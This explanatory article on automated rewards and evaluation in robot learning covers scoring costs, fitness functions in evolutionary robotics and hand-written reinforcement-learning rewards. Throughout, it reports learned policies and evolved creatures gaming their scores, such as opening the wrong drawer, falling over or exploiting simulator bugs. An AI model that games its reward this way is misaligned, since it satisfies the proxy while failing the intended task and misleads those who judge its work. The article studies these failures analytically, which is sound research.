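# Automated rewards and automated evaluation in robot learning, and their limits

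## What robots are scored on, and why scoring by people is costly

In robot learning, a computer works out a robot's movements from data instead of following a program that an engineer wrote step by step. The data may be human demonstrations or the robot's own attempts at a task. Attempts are useful only together with a judgement of how well each one went, and that judgement has mostly come from people. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for real robots, people usually either label the attempts by hand or write a scoring formula and tune it through long trial and error. Automated rewards and automated evaluation are efforts to give this work to software. They date back to the 1990s, and the newest use models that take in video of the robot together with the written instruction.

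### From a policy to a score and back

A robot arm at a kitchen counter is given the instruction "put the cup in the sink". The arm runs a policy, the learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions. Several times a second, the policy receives camera images, joint positions and the instruction, and outputs the next movements. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and its recording is a rollout. In the first episode, the gripper picks up the cup, carries it across the counter and opens too early, so the cup lands on the rim of the sink. A person or a program has to give that result a numerical score before the arm can learn from it.

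*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to train a policy on scored episodes, for a robot that folds laundry and makes espresso. The researchers run the policy and label every episode with its outcome, and a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. On the labelled episodes they train a value function, a second network that estimates from any moment in an episode how far off success still is. An action counts as good if it brought success closer than the value function predicted. The policy then trains on all the data, with a marker on each action showing whether it was good, and the cycle repeats. When the policy runs, the operators set the marker to good. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. In the cup example, the early release would be marked not good, provided the person labelling the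 episode noticed the cup on the rim.

The label enters training as a reward. A reward function is a rule that gives numbers to a robot's behaviour, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A sparse reward is given only for success, so the robot gets 1 when the cup is in the sink and 0 otherwise. A dense reward also scores the steps on the way, such as gripping the cup, lifting it and holding it over the sink. A sparse reward is easier to get right, but an arm that never gets a cup into the sink by luck can't learn from it, because every episode scores 0 and no movement looks better than any other. A dense reward solves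 this by measuring more things, any of which could be measured wrongly.

A scorer can record success, progress or preference. Success is a yes or no, but it still needs a rule. For a task with a toy eggplant and a sink, *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) counted a success only if the eggplant lay fully inside the sink when the episode ended. A progress score estimates how much of the task the robot completed. Lee and colleagues use whole numbers from 1 to 5. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) builds its score from yes/no questions, such as whether the robot grasped a marker, whether it picked the marker up, and whether the marker ended up in the cup where it belonged. A preference records only which of two rollouts went better, so the scorer doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means.

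### Proxies and errors

The owner of the kitchen wants an intact cup in the sink, but a scorer measures a proxy for that, such as whether the cup overlaps the sink in an overhead camera's image. The proxy usually agrees with the intended result. When it doesn't, a policy can raise its score without achieving that result, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an arm could pass the overhead camera test by holding the cup above the sink forever.

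That episode would be a false positive, a failure that the scorer counts as a success. A false negative is a success that the scorer counts as a failure, for example when the cup is in the sink but the arm hides it from the camera. Automatic scorers make one of these mistakes more often than the other. The grader in *ScaleEvals* made more false positives than false negatives, mostly where depth was ambiguous, something blocked the view, or the images left it unclear whether two things touched.

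To count such errors, researchers need a ground truth, either a simulator's internal state or careful human labels. Even careful human labels contain errors. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025), a second group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world rollouts. The two groups disagreed on success in 2.31% of cases and on individual rubric questions in 6.25%. If an automated scorer agreed with people much more than 97 or 98% of the time, the result would therefore be hard to interpret, at least on tasks like these.

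### Four uses of a score

Robot learning uses scores in four places, and the same mistake does very different damage in each.

Lenient scoring does the least harm when it is used to compare finished policies. Suppose two policies try to put the cup in the sink, and the one with the higher average score counts as better. A lenient scorer inflates both averages. Sandhu and colleagues had people correct the automatic grades in a sample of 525 rollouts, and the scores of all five policies fell but their order stayed the same. Leniency does real harm here only if it favours one policy over another, for example because one often leaves the cup where a failure looks like a success in the camera image.

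A robot can also use scores to choose among candidate actions while it runs. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), the policy proposes several movements, and a video model predicts an image of how each would end. A vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on both images and text, compares the predicted images, and the robot executes the movement with the best-rated image. A mistaken choice spoils one attempt but does not change the policy. However, adding candidates raises the chance that the chosen movement is the one the VLM overrates most.

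Filtering and weighting happen earlier, when engineers assemble training data. They keep the rollouts with high scores, or give them more weight, and train a policy to imitate them. A false positive adds one bad example to the training data. The damage is limited because the rollouts already exist and nobody collects new ones in response to the score.

In reinforcement learning, scoring errors can affect a growing share of episodes, because each round of training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whatever earned the score, and the next round starts from the changed policy. If the task is to put a cup in the sink and the scorer also accepts a bowl, an arm that picks up the bowl in one episode in ten at the start will come to do so more often. False negatives are less dangerous because they slow learning by withholding reward from good behaviour but do not reward bad behaviour.

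In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer while an upper one stood partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained on about a million robot and human recordings for use in reinforcement learning, data filtering and failure detection. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed (up 1.6 points, ±3.6). The fault therefore lay in the reward, but the success rate alone would not have revealed it, because success rose in both runs.

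### What a human score costs

According to Zhou and colleagues, a person who evaluates a robot by hand stays for the whole session, supervises the arm, puts the objects in a new starting position after every episode and records the result. They give the example of OpenVLA, a policy for robot arms with openly released weights. Comparing it with other policies took more than 2,500 episodes on four robot set-ups and more than 100 hours of human labour, or about 2.4 minutes per episode.

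Measuring a policy's success rate precisely takes many episodes. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the 95% margin of error on its measured success rate after $n$ episodes is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near a success rate of 50%, as *RoboLab* (2026) points out, the margin is about 30 percentage points in each direction after ten episodes and about 10 after a hundred. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that papers in that area typically use 10 to 20 real trials per condition and give no confidence intervals. With ten trials each, six successes against four is almost no evidence that one policy is better than the other.

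Comparing two policies takes fewer trials if both face the same starting positions, since only the cases where their outcomes differ help show which is better. Even so, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that detecting a difference of 20 percentage points at conventional statistical power takes 57 matched pairs, or 114 episodes for one task.

The human time this takes depends on the laboratory and on which work it counts. Sandhu and colleagues timed their own manual baseline, with one operator per robot station, at 14.8 rollouts an hour and four hours of active work per 100 rollouts. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with a standardised reset procedure, ran 180 physical trials in 202 minutes. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed only the resets, on multi-step tasks. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) collected 2,520 human-scored rollouts on small arms whose cells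 cost a few hundred dollars each, with one operator for three cells. The last column below applies each rate to the 114 episodes of a single comparison.

| Source | What the time covers | Per episode | 114 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhu and colleagues | Station time, start to finish | 4.1 min | 7.7 hours |
| Sandhu and colleagues | Active human work | 2.4 min | 4.6 hours |
| *RoboDojo* | Reset, computation and robot motion | 1.1 min | 2.1 hours |
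| Jiang and colleagues | Manual reset only | 53 s | 1.7 hours |
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | Active reset and scoring | about 10 s | 19 min |

The lowest figure is the least reliable, because the *ArmnetBench* team estimated it afterwards and left out the time the operator spent watching the three cells between resets. The figure of 2.4 minutes matches the OpenVLA total and is probably the better guide for a laboratory with full-size arms and varied tasks.

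At that rate, one comparison on one task takes a little over half a working day. A general-purpose policy needs to be tested on many tasks, and ten would take about 46 hours. Detecting a difference of 10 points instead of 20 requires roughly four times as many episodes, or about 18 hours for a single task, if the two policies disagree as often as before. The TRI LBM Team ran 1,800 controlled real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, without telling the evaluators which policy they were watching. At 2.4 minutes each, those trials would take 72 hours of active work.

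Training requires scoring even more episodes. Each training run in *CriticHack* took 40 rounds of 126 episodes, or 5,040 in all. These ran in simulation, where a reset takes no human effort. On a physical arm, one run would occupy a person for about 200 hours at 2.4 minutes an episode, or 14 hours at ten seconds an episode. Luo and colleagues did five such runs with Robometer as the reward, to make sure the result was not due to chance.

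### What it would take to scale

Automated scoring can carry robot learning past the limits of human supervision only if it passes four tests.

1. The score must be cheap per episode. The bar is the human cost just given, somewhere between ten seconds and a few minutes of a person's time, plus the computing that the scorer itself needs.

2. The score must be accurate on new tasks. A success detector that works for the cup and the sink, but needs fresh labels for the drawer, ties human effort to the number of tasks. The system of Zhou and colleagues needs one to three hours of human work for each new task. That is a bargain for a task a laboratory will test for months and a poor one for a task it will test once.

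3. The score must stay accurate once a policy trains on it. Accuracy on old recordings is a reasonable first check: in simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policies that it trained. But training changes which episodes occur, and the drawer experiment shows how a reward that looks sound at the start can reinforce one particular kind of failure.

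4. The score must not move the human work elsewhere. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that leaving human effort out of the accounts overstates a robot's autonomy, and asks for resets and assisted successes to be reported separately. The resets matter most here. *ArmnetBench* names them as the main manual step, so a perfect automatic scorer would still leave an operator beside the arm, putting cups back on the counter. Automating the reset can in turn create work of its own. Jiang and colleagues tested reset policies that had each learned to tidy up after one task, from 30 to 40 human demonstrations for every way the task could end. These restored the scene in 52% of episodes on their own tasks, and in 1.3% when the objects stayed the same and only the goals changed.

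## Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics

In the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics already needed more scores than people could give. They bred robot controllers, and sometimes whole robot bodies, by a computer imitation of natural selection. (A controller is the field's word for a policy.)

An evolutionary run starts with a population of controllers whose settings, such as the connection strengths of a small neural network, are random. Each controller drives the robot for one episode, in a simulator or on hardware, and a fitness function gives the episode a numerical score. The software keeps the controllers with the highest scores and replaces the rest with altered copies of them. Mutation changes a few settings at random, and crossover mixes the settings of two parents. The software then tests the new population in the same way, and each cycle is called a generation.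 The algorithm uses the scores only to rank the controllers and never works out which movements produced them, so a designer can score anything that a program can measure.

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveyed this work, mainly where it involved physical robots. Populations commonly had 20 to 100 members, and most tasks took 20 to 300 generations, which works out to between 400 and 30,000 episodes per run. At 2.4 minutes of human work per episode, a 30,000-episode run would take a person 1,200 hours.

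### How much of the solution the designer supplies

Nelson and colleagues rank fitness functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution to write them. They want to determine how much a robot learned and how much its designer supplied.

| Class | Prior knowledge | Example | What earns fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Robot that imitates a person's remote control | Matching the recorded motor commands |
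| Behavioural | High | Khepera, a wheeled robot 5 cm across | Driving fast and straight, away from walls |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Camera on an overhead gantry | Leaving a wall, then nearing a target, then choosing a triangle over a rectangle |
| Tailored | Moderate | Wheeled robot that herds another robot | Full marks for reaching the goal area, part marks for ending near it |
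| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Simulated Khepera with a gripper | Dropping a peg outside the arena quickly, from harder and harder starting positions |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Predator and prey robots | Time until contact, short for the predator and long for the prey |
| Aggregate | Very low | AIBO, Sony's robot dog | Distance between a ball's first and last positions |

The Khepera example comes from a 1996 experiment by Floreano and Mondada. At each moment the robot earned

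$$f = \bar v\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{|v_l-v_r|}\bigr)\,(1-s)$$

where $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the left and right wheels, $\bar v$ is their mean, and $s$ is the strongest reading from the infrared sensors that detect walls. The factors multiply, so one bad factor ruins the score. A parked robot loses the first, a robot that turns sharply loses the second, and a robot with its nose against a wall loses the third. After 50 generations on the physical robot, the best controller could drive around a small maze indefinitely without hitting anything. But no term measured whether the robot got anywhere. The designers had decided in advance that driving fast and straight, away from walls, was the way to get around a maze.

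The same team then deleted the factor for straight driving and gave the robot a simulated battery, which it could recharge at a spot marked by a light. With this shorter formula, the controllers evolved more elaborate behaviour than before, returning to the light. The formula had no term for the battery, but a robot with a flat battery stands still, which lowers its average speed.

Detailed fitness functions can leave little to evolve. For an eight-legged walking robot, one researcher wrote a function with a separate rule for each of four sensor situations, such as an obstacle on the right or a bump in front. Nelson and colleagues regard this as a roundabout way of programming a solution the designer already had. The extra terms are also often unnecessary. One group scored a six-legged robot on its strides, motor current, balance and how often its belly scraped the floor, and it evolved efficient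 gaits within 50 generations. Another group scored a six-legged robot only on how far it walked on a treadmill, and it evolved working gaits after 23 generations. Because the robots differed, these results don't show that the simpler score is faster, but they do show that a robot can learn to walk without the other terms.

### Scores that start at zero or lead to a dead end

A bare score works for walking because almost any twitch moves the robot a little. But if a robot must find objects, carry them to a nest and drop them there, and its fitness is the number of objects at the nest, a random neural network will almost never deliver one. If every controller scores zero, selection is random and the population does not improve. This is called the bootstrap problem, and it resembles the case of the arm that never gets a cup into the sink by luck. If one random controller in 10,000 could deliver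 an object, a first generation of 100 would have about a 1% chance of containing one.

The incremental classes in the table are attempts to get around this. The gantry robot's designers used three formulas in turn, for 20 generations each, and ended with controllers that could tell the triangle from the rectangle. The peg task kept a single formula but changed the starting conditions. The robot started with the peg in its gripper for the first 100 generations, with the peg directly in front of it for the next 400, and at a random place in the arena for the last 100. In both cases, the designer has to know a workable order for learning the parts. Tailored functions instead give partial credit, which is called reward shaping in reinforcement learning.

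Nelson and Grant used a fallback in a game where two teams of robots searched a maze for each other's home marker. Wins, draws and losses decided every controller's fitness if any controller in the population could win. If none could, the software scored them mainly on how far they travelled. The opponents came from the same population, so the game became harder as the population improved, without anyone rewriting the formula. Competition doesn't guarantee steady progress, though. In the predator and prey experiment, both sides were competent after 25 generations, and then their performance rose and fell in cycles.

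A fitness function can also be deceptive, meaning that the score can rise steadily while leading the search to a dead end. Suppose fitness is the robot's closeness to a light, and a U-shaped wall stands between them with its open side facing the robot. Controllers that drive into the U score well. A controller that backs out must first move away from the light. Unless it then gets all the way around the wall, it scores worse, so selection removes it.

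There is evidence that a lineage can lose fitness on the way to a good solution. In Avida, a platform on which small self-copying programs evolve, Lenski and colleagues traced the ancestors of programs that had evolved a difficult logical function. In two cases, a mutation in the successful lineage had cut fitness by half. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded the ancestors with those mutations.

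### Falling creatures, pole-vaulters and vibrating robots

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and controllers could both mutate. A run of 100 generations of 300 creatures took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer. Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) how his first attempts to evolve walking went wrong.

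Sims measured fitness as a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. When a rigid tower tips over, its centre moves sideways by about half its height, so a taller body scores higher even without any muscles. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle force until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so that any collapse was over before he began measuring speed. Ten years later, another group that evolved walking robots out of LEGO parts still needed a settling period for the same reason.

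In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, Sims (1994) scored creatures by having pairs compete for control of a cube, but some still won by growing very tall and falling onto it. He responded by starting taller creatures further from the cube.

Peter Krcah's experiments in evolving jumping creatures are a better warning, because his fix to the fitness function also failed. He first measured fitness as the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally one produced a tall tower that never moved, since its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, which a static tower can't raise.

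The new scores included jumps almost ten times better than before, again from very tall creatures. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. The foot had been the lowest block, so the height of its swing counted as a jump. Recalculating which block was lowest at every moment would have prevented this, since the head was near the ground while the foot was high. Such fixes are easy to see afterwards, and Lehman and colleagues warn their readers about this kind of hindsight.

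Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots out of small cells, and their trouble came from the simulator. A simulator advances in steps, and to save computing time theirs took longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the software detected a collision, and the software then pushed them back out. That push added energy which the robot's muscles had not supplied. If the correction acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, a cell that moves down at speed $v$ during a step of length $\Delta t$ can gain up to about

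$$\tfrac12 k\,(v\,\Delta t)^2$$

so a step twice as long gives four times the energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

It is harder to say how common such failures are. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and printed 32 as a greatest-hits collection. They believe a mismatch between the intended goal and the fitness function is probably the most common kind of surprise, but they leave a proper survey to future work. The evidence from Nelson and colleagues is biased the other way, toward successes, since they think most attempts that produced no working controller went unpublished. The anecdotes are good evidence that the failure recurs in different laboratories and with different software,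 but they can't be used to estimate its rate.

### Wrong measures, faulty simulators and the reality gap

We can tell a wrong measure from a faulty simulator by imagining the same movement on a physical robot. Sims's tower would fall over in a laboratory too, and Krcah's pole would still swing its foot into the air. Their simulators predicted the movement correctly, but the formulas rewarded the wrong thing, so better physics would not have helped. Cheney's robots, however, could not shake themselves across a real floor. Distance travelled was a sensible measure of locomotion, and refining it would not have helped, because the simulator produced distances that no physical body could cover.

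Some of the creatures Sims evolved moved by exploiting errors in the physics simulation. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the numerical integration built up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey repeated Sims's work on ordinary PCs with ready-made physics software and reported deficiencies in the software.

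In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They commanded a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so the solutions received a perfect score.

Even a simulator without bugs can give misleading results, because its friction, motors and sensors never quite match the real ones. The resulting difference between how a controller performs in simulation and how it performs on the robot is called the reality gap. The LEGO robot moved about 14 cm a minute, roughly half as far as its simulated version over the same number of control steps. Selection probably makes the gap wider than it would be for a controller designed by hand. The top candidates among thousands rank highest partly because the simulator's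 errors happened to raise their scores.

Adding random noise to the simulator helps because it keeps a controller from depending on exact values that exist only in software. By 2008 many groups had moved evolved controllers onto working robots, so the gap between simulation and reality was manageable for simple tasks on small machines.

### Repairs, and what they left unsolved

*Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection in evolutionary robotics, separates goal refiners, which change what counts as a good solution, from process helpers, which make a good solution easier to find. The incremental methods are process helpers, so they would not have helped Krcah, whose search was already working very well.

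Researchers usually responded to a loophole by patching the formula or the simulator, which refines the goal but depends on somebody noticing the problem. Krcah's numbers looked like a breakthrough until he watched the creatures, and Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their simulations produce. Looking at the winners of a run is far less work than judging 30,000 episodes, so automation still saves a great deal of labour. But each patch closes only the loophole that someone has found. When William Punch and a group of physicists evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the first result put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but ended the collaboration after the next result broke a different physical law. People did all of this rewriting by hand, whereas later researchers used language models to evolve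 the scoring code.

Another approach is to score several things separately. A multi-objective algorithm discards a controller only if some rival is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, so nobody has to decide how much each score should count relative to the others. Barlow and colleagues evolved a flight controller this way, with scores for approaching a beacon, circling it closely, flying level and avoiding abrupt turns. They used the first score alone for 200 generations to get past the bootstrap problem, then all four for another 400. Choosing such scores takes considerable knowledge of what good performance looks like, and a controller can still perform badly on anything they don't measure. Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, note that most studies ignore energy use, and add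 a battery model to their simulator so that consumption counts towards fitness.

Novelty search drops the goal altogether while the search is running. Kenneth Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing the ones they like. He was breeding variations of an alien face when its eyes sank and began to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car that he had never set out to make. The algorithm he then developed with Joel Lehman selects whatever behaves most differently from what came before. A common measure of the novelty of a controller $x$ is

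$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}\bigl(b(x),\,b(\mu_i)\bigr)$$

where $b$ is a short description of a controller's behaviour, such as the robot's final position, and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ controllers that behaved most like $x$, from the present population and an archive of earlier ones. In the U-shaped wall example, the first robot to end in the pocket is novel and the fiftieth is not, so selection moves on to robots that end elsewhere, including those that back out.

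This deals with deception, but someone must still choose $b$, and a poor choice fills the archive with behaviours that differ only in irrelevant ways. Most new behaviours in a large space are also useless. A related algorithm, MAP-Elites, uses the score again, keeping the best controller found for each type of behaviour. Cully and colleagues used it on a simulated six-legged robot, sorting gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and keeping the fastest of each type. A damaged physical robot could then try gaits from this collection and, in under two minutes, find one that worked. The researchers had assumed that no gait could keep every foot off the ground the whole time, but the algorithm found one that did, with the robot flipped onto its back and walking on its elbows.

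Evolving controllers on a physical robot avoids the simulator and its bugs, but it is slow. One group needed about 200 hours to evolve a population of 75 controllers for 50 generations on a service robot more than a metre tall, or a little over three minutes per evaluation. A common compromise is to run most generations in simulation and the last ones on the robot, as in a Khepera experiment with 200 simulated generations and 20 physical ones. Scoring a physical robot also requires instruments, because the robot has no internal record of where it is. Laboratories used treadmills, overhead cameras and a trailing wheel with an odometer.

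Evolving a design on real hardware does not guarantee that it will work elsewhere. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only on that chip and near the laboratory's temperature, because it relied on quirks of the chip's manufacture.

By 2008 the most complex evolved robots combined three or four simple skills, such as finding a peg, picking it up and dropping it outside an arena. Nelson and colleagues attributed this limit more to the fitness functions than to the efficiency of the algorithms, and observed that robot learning without evolution had mostly run into the same problem.

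## Hand-written rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward also runs into the bootstrap problem, and designers usually respond by adding dense terms. A computer can then apply the reward formula to millions of episodes with almost no further human effort, so the human work is in writing it. Most of that work is trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

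### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a policy to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not punish riding away from it. The policy learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it earned reward while approaching the goal and received no penalty while riding away. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable, so it carried little risk of a fall.

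Suppose a robot stands ten steps from a goal, has 200 steps to use, and earns +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for each step away. It earns 10 by walking straight to the goal, but 100 by pacing one step forward and one step back until time runs out.

With a time limit and no discounting, a bonus for reaching the goal does not help, however large it is. The robot can pace for 190 steps, collect 95 points, and then use its last ten steps to walk to the goal. This earns 105 points plus the bonus, while going straight there earns 10 points plus the bonus. With discounting and no time limit, a large enough bonus does make the robot go straight to the goal, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the bonus has to exceed about 49 points, which few designers would guess.

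A better repair is to charge one point for every step away. Pacing then earns nothing, and the straight walk still earns 10.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this repair. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives a number to every state of the robot and its surroundings, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

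$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem is that adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chose.

The reason is that almost everything cancels. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

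The potential of the second state, for example, enters the sum once as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, when the robot arrives there, and once as $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, when it leaves, so the two cancel. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. The robot can't change where it started, and the last term vanishes if the episode goes on forever or if the designer gives every ending state a potential of zero. Every policy then receives the same extra amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

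Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the extra rewards over a loop sum to $\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_0)=0$ because the robot ends where it began, so a lap on the bicycle earns nothing. With discounting, one loop can leave a small remainder. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot ten steps from the goal gains about 0.2 by stepping forward and back. But if it paces forever, its extra rewards add up to 10, the same as it would collect by walking to the goal, so it gains nothing by staying away.

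Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change that lacks this form can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the task. They traced several well-known shaping faults to such changes.

The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves for several algorithms that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial value estimates already include the potential. A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and a bad guess slows learning. In the example of the light behind a U-shaped wall, straight-line distance would give the pocket a high initial value estimate, which the learner would have to unlearn. The ideal potential is the true value of every state, though a designer who knew those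 values would not need to train the robot. With that potential, the best action would score zero on average and every other action less, so the robot would only need to look one step ahead.

The theorem also does not correct a flawed task reward. If the success rule accepts a cup that the arm holds above the sink, the best policy holds the cup there, with or without shaping.

Most designers don't use potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as giving bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. A robot can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route scores best. A bonus given at every step is riskier because it can favour longer episodes and a late finish.

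### Stacking one brick on another

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) built a reward from subgoals and described the problems they ran into. Their simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the arm was rewarded only once the bricks were stacked, it never learned the task.

The researchers then gave a reward of 0.25 when the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which should happen only if the arm is holding it. The arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. A further reward of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick helped it learn to grasp much faster, but it learned to stack only after they added two smooth terms. One rose as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its place on the other brick.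 The reward for stacked bricks remained 1.

This formula came after several failures. In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping term measured height at the wrong point on the brick. If that point is on the underside, for instance, turning the brick upside down raises the point by the brick's height. Krcah's pole-vaulting creatures had exploited the same kind of error. In another version, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, and neither the reaching term nor the grasping term measured whether the grasp allowed stacking.

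In a further version, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it. Holding the brick earned reward at every step, while stacking it meant passing through a moment when the grasping reward had stopped and the stacking reward had not yet begun. A potential-based reward would have removed the incentive to keep holding, since it rewards the lift once and then gives zero or slightly negative reward for each further step of holding. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which is a fair description here because in each case the arm did what the formula rewarded.

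Popov and colleagues also managed without most of the reward formula. They started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack, so some began with the brick nearly in place. The plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and all the policies learned the task within a million time steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. These starting positions resemble the one in the peg task from evolutionary robotics, where the robot began with the peg in its gripper. However, Popov's method needs a trained controller or a human demonstrator, so the human work shifts from writing the reward to providing the starting positions.

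### How experts tune a reward

In a controlled study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants from four US universities an hour each to design rewards for training a simulated animal on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The animal is hungry unless it has just eaten. Its task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

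Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Shaping was unnecessary because all the available algorithms could learn from the task score, but 97% of participants shaped their reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53% submitted one whose best policy was wrong for the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most of these faults appeared only when food and water were far apart: 83% of the rewards were correct when the two were in neighbouring corners, and 47% when they were in opposite corners. The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates, so the results may not apply to people who have designed rewards for years.

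One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The animal collects 0.3 on every step it spends at the water, so the best policy is to stand there drinking until the episode ends. The bicycle rode in circles for the same reason. The participant's values look sensible as a ranking of how pleasant each state is, and Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants graded states this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

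The study also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards, that is, tuned them to one algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. The researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward a participant had tried. They counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier reward by the same person beat it, on at least one algorithm, by a margin of four fed steps per episode on average. This happened for 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. The margin was low, but some gaps were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per episode with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that gave 0.2.

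The computational experiments are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on a few people's choices. Booth and colleagues trained a simple algorithm on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the task score they produced. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated the comparison with four algorithms and 107 rewards that participants had written, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task score.

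This evidence comes from one toy problem, and robot rewards may behave differently. If the result carries over, a laboratory that changes its algorithm may have to tune its rewards again, and comparing two algorithms on a tuned reward favours the one the designer used to tune it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward that defines the task and measures success, and another that the designer treats as a setting of the algorithm and may change freely to speed up learning.

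### Better learners and faulty rewards

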